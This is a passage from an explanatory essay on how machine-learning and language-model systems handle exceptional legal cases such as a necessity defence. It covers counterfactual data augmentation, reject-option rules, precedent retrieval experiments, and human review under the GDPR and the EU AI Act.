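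Judges may also recognise a good reason for leniency and not act on it. Many of those Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have. A score can offer some protection, because a judge who released a low-scoring defendant can point to it afterwards. This may be one reason recommendations themselves influence decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2024) studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others, and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. The effect across all cases is probably much smaller. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that such tools have had at most a modest effect on bail and sentencing decisions.

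### Risk and blame

Youth can be a reason for a lighter sentence, but it also raises the predicted risk of reoffending, which can be a reason for a harsher one. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* argues that judges can in theory balance the two, but that this may never happen when they rely on a score, because scores often give age a heavy weight in a way that isn't fully transparent. Suppose two burglars committed the same crime, and a score puts the 19-year-old's risk of reoffending at 50% and the 40-year-old's at 25%. If the whole difference comes from age, a judge who wants to treat youth as a reason for leniency needs to know that. If it comes from the younger man's four earlier burglaries, she might reasonably decide otherwise, but she can't tell from the percentages alone which is the case.

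In necessity cases, a defendant's risk of reoffending can be unrelated to blame. A mountain guide who works outdoors every winter may well have to break into another cabin, so an accurate score could rate him a high risk. He would still deserve an acquittal each time he had no other way to survive. A visitor who burned a stranger's antique furniture to avoid an uncomfortable night, and who will never go near a mountain again, is a very low risk but has no good defence. Better predictions of reoffending would not help a court decide either case, because the likelihood of reoffending doesn't determine whether the act was justified. Balagopalan and colleagues observe that courts already use factual predictions of this kind to reach normative judgments about bail, sentencing and probation.

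Researchers could rank the bail judges by what released defendants did later, but nothing that happened later can show whether the hiker deserved to go free. So the finding that 90% of judges did worse than a score doesn't mean that 90% would do worse than a model at recognising necessity. The leniency of Virginia's judges doesn't show that they would do better, either.

Some of what went wrong in the bail courts could still happen in a necessity case. A judge who has just learned that another man lied about a storm may find the hiker less believable, much as the weaker bail judges became harsher after an unrelated arrest. Two hikers who did the same thing on the same night could then get different verdicts, at least one of which would be wrong.

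## What helps a learned system with exceptional cases?

Giving the hiker's case to a judge instead of a model doesn't guarantee that the storm will get its proper weight. Developers have tried adding unusual cases to the training data, having the model pass difficult cases to a person, and giving it legal rules and precedents. Legislators have relied more on procedure, such as hearings and appeals.

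### Rewriting cases so that the answer changes

If a record contains few exceptions, people can write more. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid workers on Mechanical Turk to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and vice versa, without making unnecessary changes. In one review, "worst" became "wildest" and three stars became eight. When such rewrites are added to the original examples, researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data.

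The method works because the editors leave some words unchanged. In the original reviews, "romantic" was associated with praise and "horror" with complaints, so simple classifiers used both words as evidence. After the rewriting, each romantic film had one good review and one bad one, so "romantic" no longer predicted whether a review was good or bad.

A support vector classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews got 80% of original test reviews right but only 51% of rewritten ones, about the same as guessing. Training on both kinds raised these figures to 83.7% and 87.3%. Training on an equal amount of only original data gave 85.1% and 54.3%, so the larger training set explains little of the gain on rewritten reviews. BERT, an early language model, got 82.2% of the rewritten reviews right after training only on original ones, and 95.1% after training on both. On Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews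 and Twitter posts, training on both kinds gave better results than training on an equal amount of original data in 14 of 15 comparisons.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a drawback of training on examples edited to change their labels. If editors change one relevant feature and never touch another, the second looks irrelevant to the model. In their example, a picture shows two children eating pizza, and an editor makes the caption "two children are eating" false by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model trained on many such edits may rely only on the verb and wrongly accept a caption that says three children are eating.

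Joshi and He trained models on sentence pairs that editors had changed in only one way. A model trained on inserted words got 79.3% right on other insertions, compared with 74.9% for a model trained on the same number of ordinary examples. But on sentences that editors had changed by adding or removing a negation, it got only 55.0% right, compared with 69.3% for the ordinary model. In a simplified mathematical version of the problem, they show that incomplete editing does more harm than good when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the relevant signal. Training on more types of edit helped on other data.

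If an editor always turns guilty break-ins into innocent ones by adding a blizzard, a model trained on those edits could ignore chlorine. The matched criminal cases had a related problem, since a model could score well by detecting an added exonerating passage.

Newer results are also mixed. In *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of opinions about particular features of a product or service, augmentation raised accuracy on altered pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%. Ordinary accuracy rose only from 87.2% to 88.4%, so that measure alone would hardly show the benefit. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that augmentation generally made models more robust at sorting texts by topic. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it made them less robust in English, although training on several languages together helped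 in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili.

### Generating rare legal cases

Developers can also generate training cases from statutes. In *ASP2LJ* (2025), GPT-4o writes each case to fit several randomly chosen Chinese legal provisions, including the facts, the accusation and the defendant's reply. Random selection gives rarely used provisions the same chance of being included as common ones. The generated cases contain no verdicts, so nobody has to label them. Two copies of a small Qwen model then argue each case as opposing lawyers, GPT-4o grades the arguments, and further training makes the model more likely to produce arguments like the high-scoring ones.

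The researchers tested the system on 120 real cases of rare types. Its score for naming the charge was 0.850, compared with 0.759 for the small model alone and 0.835 for GPT-4. On prison terms it scored only 0.161, compared with 0.439 for GPT-4, so the training did not make the small model good at assessing how serious a case was.

It is unclear how much the generated cases contributed, because the full system also searched past judgments and statutes, and no experiment removed only the generated cases. The charge score fell to 0.823 without the lawyers' training and to 0.779 without the search. The generated cases also helped train the search tool, so their contribution overlaps with that of the search.

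A rare type of case also differs from an exception within a common type. The hiker, for example, could face an everyday charge. A generator that works from statutes could write a story about a storm if it happened to draw the provision on necessity, but it will rarely produce an exception that no statute mentions.

### When should a model pass a case on?

A model can also decline to answer. Suppose a wrong verdict costs 1, a right one costs nothing, and passing the case to a person costs c. If the model gives its preferred verdict the probability p, then deciding costs 1 − p on average. Passing the case on is cheaper when 1 − p > c, or

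p < 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, which Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, trace to work by C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the version for two possible answers. With c = 0.2, the model convicts if the probability of guilt is above 80%, acquits if it is below 20%, and otherwise declines to decide.

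The 100 January break-in files, with their 63% chance of conviction, would all go to a person, who might find out about the hypothermia. But the model would still convict everyone in the earlier group of 1,000 files, where it put the chance of guilt at 99% and ten people were innocent. Raising the penalty for a wrongful conviction from 1 to 10 would not change this, because the average penalty for convicting would be 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, still less than the 0.2 for sending a file to a person. Only a penalty above 20 would send these files to a person, and then all 1,000 would go, since the model can't distinguish the innocent people from the guilty ones.

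Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that judges must deliver a judgment even when the law has a gap. A court can therefore use Chow's rule to decide who handles a case, but someone still has to decide it. This may leave people with a heavy workload, since in the civil litigation study, win-or-loss forecasts that were at least 95% accurate covered only about 5% of the documents.

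### Confident about an unfamiliar case

Chow's rule gives the lowest average loss if the probabilities are correct, but they often aren't for unfamiliar cases. In the ski district, the model was about 99% sure whenever its two cues agreed, yet it was right in only 23% of those cases. With c = 0.2, the model would have decided all of them itself. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) reported that a classifier's top probability, used alone, is a misleading measure of confidence, including on out-of-distribution cases. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) gives an example where the best policy is to pass on every case, but Chow's rule accepts them all.

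A survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, separates ambiguity, where the familiar evidence points both ways, from novelty, where the case is unlike the training data. *Plugin estimators* combines the two in one rule. The system passes a case on when

(1 − a − b)(1 − p) + b/s > a,

where a is the cost of passing on a familiar case, b is the cost of deciding an unfamiliar one, and s is how many times likelier such a file is among familiar cases than among unfamiliar ones. With a = 0.2, b = 0.1 and p = 0.99, a file with s = 10 gives 0.017, so the model decides. A file with s = 0.1 gives about 1.007, and the model passes it on despite being 99% sure.

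To estimate s, though, developers need some idea of what unfamiliar cases look like. A burglary file that leaves out the storm looks like any other, so the rule would not send it to anyone.

Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use another method, conformal prediction, which labels the new case with each possible verdict in turn and measures how strange it then looks beside earlier cases. Suppose that, of 100 cases including the hiker's, three look at least as strange as the hiker's file when it is labeled "guilty", and two when it is labeled "not guilty". The two verdicts get values of 0.03 and 0.02. If the court has set the limit at 0.05, the system rejects both verdicts and passes the case on as unfamiliar. If both values were above the limit, it would pass the case on as ambiguous.

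In the long run, the correct verdict is missing from the remaining set in only 5% of cases. The error rate can be higher among the cases the system decides, where one verdict remains. Suppose two verdicts remain in 40% of cases, none in 1%, and one in 59%. The sets with both verdicts always include the correct one, and the empty sets account for one percentage point of error. The other four points fall on the 59%, an error rate of 6.8%. The guarantee also assumes that every order of the cases was equally likely, which is false once the court moves to a ski district. And it covers all cases together, so the system could get every necessity case wrong without exceeding 5% overall.

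### Who receives the case

Chow's rule gives passing a case on a fixed cost, whoever receives it. In learning to defer, developers also estimate how often the person will be wrong. If that chance is h and the person's time costs t, the system should pass a case on when

1 − p > h + t.

If the model is 75% sure and t is 0.05, it should pass the case to a judge who is wrong 10% of the time but not to one who is wrong 30% of the time. This matters for bail, where most judges in one city did worse than the score when they overrode it. Estimating h requires cases with both a person's decision and a known right answer. Bail files contain such cases only for released defendants, and necessity files contain none.

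For language models, it is less clear what to use for p. One option is to ask the same question several times and pass the question on if the answers differ. This misses errors that a model makes every time. In the car wash test, 33 of the 53 models that Wunderlich tested chose walking all ten times, so the check would not have passed the question on for any of those 33.

### Looking back and looking ahead

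Another approach is to make the system reason from rules and earlier cases, as lawyers do. In *Legal Cases*, the computer scientist Bench-Capon argues that learning from past decisions is the wrong model for deciding new cases. A machine learning system is trained to reproduce the classification of old cases, but a judge with a new kind of case makes a rule to settle it and to guide later courts. That rule may depend on a feature that no earlier judgment considered.

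On this view, a judge's acquittal of the hiker fleeing chlorine succeeds if lawyers come to accept its reasoning and it survives any appeal. The judge isn't discovering a pattern in old break-ins, and there is no independent fact for the verdict to match. Courts can also build on very few cases. HYPO, a well-known program that reasoned from precedents, used fewer than 30, while a learned system needs many ordinary cases.

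Bench-Capon adds that learned systems had long been stuck at about 80% accuracy, while programs with hand-written legal knowledge generally reported over 90%. The comparison is weak because the programs worked on different problems, and people had often already picked out the relevant features of the cases. The 80% figure also predates today's language models. His point about new rules doesn't depend on either number. However, a language model can at least propose a rule and argue for it, which the systems he criticised could not.

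Franklin had described an obstacle for the hand-written alternative some years earlier. His example is the dispute over a record-breaking baseball in 2001. Alex Popov had partly caught the ball when a crowd knocked him down, and Patrick Hayashi, who was not one of the attackers, picked it up. The court considered precedents about hunting. One held that chasing a fox with hounds did not make it the hunter's property, and another that a harpooned whale that washed ashore still belonged to the man who had harpooned it.

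A legal dispute over a baseball resembles one over a whale only in that someone had nearly secured the object before losing it. A program can use such precedents only if it has information about which similarities matter. Franklin asks whether people must supply that information or a system could find it itself. Weighing reasons is even harder, because somebody has to specify how much each one counts.

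His criticism and Bench-Capon's therefore concern different parts of the task. Formal rules make it easier to inspect a decision about the hiker, but someone still has to know that wet clothes in a blizzard are more urgent than a broken window. Language models have made supplying that knowledge easier, since they add a great deal of everyday knowledge to the rules.

### Giving models precedents

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, tested how much legal material helps language models, using 13 cases on freedom of assembly from the European Court of Human Rights. Models read a short official summary of the facts, predicted whether the court had found a violation, and gave reasons. The seven set-ups included GPT-5 twice, with low and high reasoning effort.

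| Material supplied besides the facts | Outcomes matching the court's |
|---|---|
| None | 72.9% |
| Explanation of the legal test | 74.9% |
| Similar passages from the court's guide to its case law | 80.2% |
| A structured map of legal questions and precedents | 87.2% |
| Passages and map, side by side | 90.1% |
| Passages and map, merged into an outline | 95.6% |

Explaining the test to the models made no significant difference, probably because they had already learned it. Precedents helped more, and helped most when another step had organised them around the questions in the case. This suggests that listing the conditions for necessity may add little, while decided cases about storms and floods could help a model apply them.

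The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. When given similar passages, GPT-4o went from 10 correct cases to all 13, but GPT-5 with high reasoning effort fell from 11 to 7. More precedent can evidently mislead a model that was doing well without it.

Memorisation could also have affected the results. The court decided all 13 cases after the training data of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ended, so neither model could have memorised the outcomes. But GPT-5, which prepared the merged outlines for every model, has training data up to September 2024 and could have seen some of them. The guide dates from 2025, so the retrieved passages could also have discussed some of the test cases. Engel and colleagues consider memorisation only in the models that gave the answers. Under the instructions, the outlines should contain no predictions, which reduces the risk but does not remove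 it.

The court has also decided hundreds of assembly cases, so there was plenty of precedent to retrieve. A hiker with a new excuse would have no close precedent. Linna and Linna conclude that retrieval, teams of agents and combinations of language models with formal logic can solve narrow legal problems but not those that call for discretion. They add that training on legal texts doesn't help a model work out whether someone was in a particular place at a particular time.

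### Hearings, hardship clauses and appeals

A hearing can supply the missing fact. If the police report leaves out the storm, the hiker can describe it, show the messages he sent that night and name the doctor who treated his frostbite. He only needs to know the accusation and have a chance to answer it before the decision is final. Body camera footage and weather records can also help, but the hiker has the most reason to look for them.

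A hardship clause allows an official to depart from a rule that would be unbearably harsh in a particular case. Under section 765a of the German Code of Civil Procedure, for example, a court can halt an eviction if very special circumstances would make it an immoral hardship. The clause doesn't list those circumstances, so it can cover ones nobody foresaw. But if a model trained on past applications decides who qualifies, it will still have few unusual cases to learn from.

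Appeals correct errors only for people who appeal. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal and 60 win. That leaves 940 errors, which a record of the original decisions would still label as correct refusals. A court of appeal may also know less about the facts than the first court, as with the Swiss judgments, which become more summarised at each level.

### Human review in European law

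Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on it. The hiker's prosecution would fall under a separate directive on police and criminal justice, which has a similar restriction.

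Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, stop them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much. High-risk systems include many used for credit scoring and tools that help judges apply the law to facts. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for these uses, to December 2027 at the latest.

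Neither article guarantees that the reviewer will learn anything new. A reviewer who reads the same file as the model can notice a storm that the model ignored, but not one that the officer left out of the file. The hiker could report that storm, so in this respect the GDPR right to give one's own view is more useful to the hiker than the right to human review.

There is little evidence that reviewers catch circumstances the system missed. The bail studies come closest, but they measured later misconduct, not whether anybody noticed an excuse. A direct test would add a decisive circumstance to some files, or have the accused person mention it, and count how often reviewers corrected a wrong recommendation. It would also include files without such a circumstance, to count how often reviewers changed a correct recommendation to a wrong one.

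Workload also affects whether judges catch exceptional cases. Engel and colleagues mention two German systems, FRAUKE and OLGA, that draft decisions in mass litigation over air passengers' rights and diesel cars, with a judge checking each draft. They expect judges with heavy caseloads to be tempted to trust the machine. If nearly every draft is right, a judge who approves them all will seldom be wrong but will miss the unusual cases.

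### Matching remedies to causes

| Cause of failure | Altered or generated cases | Passing cases on | Rules and precedents | Hearing and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few exceptions in the record | Helps with kinds the editors think of | Helps if the model is unsure | Helps where the law covers them | Helps one person at a time |
| A shortcut | Helps if the edits vary enough | Little help, as the model is often confident | May draw attention to the right facts | Helps if the reviewer checks the reasons |
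| A fact missing from the file | No help | Helps only if someone investigates | No help | A hearing can supply it |
| A case unlike any before | Little help | Helps if the system detects the novelty | Helps if the rule's purpose is clear | Helps if the reviewer has discretion |
| No suitable exception in the law | No help | No help by itself | Little help | A hardship clause can provide one |

None of the four can observe what would have happened if the hiker had stayed outside.

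The remedies also depend on one another. A hearing helps little if the model that reads the transcript has learned to ignore excuses, and a model trained on varied cases still needs the transcript to benefit much from that training. An audit of past errors should guide the choice between spending money on more training data and spending it on asking people what happened. If most of the overlooked circumstances were already in the files, better training or a better model may be enough. If they came out only on appeal, longer hearings would be a better use of the money.
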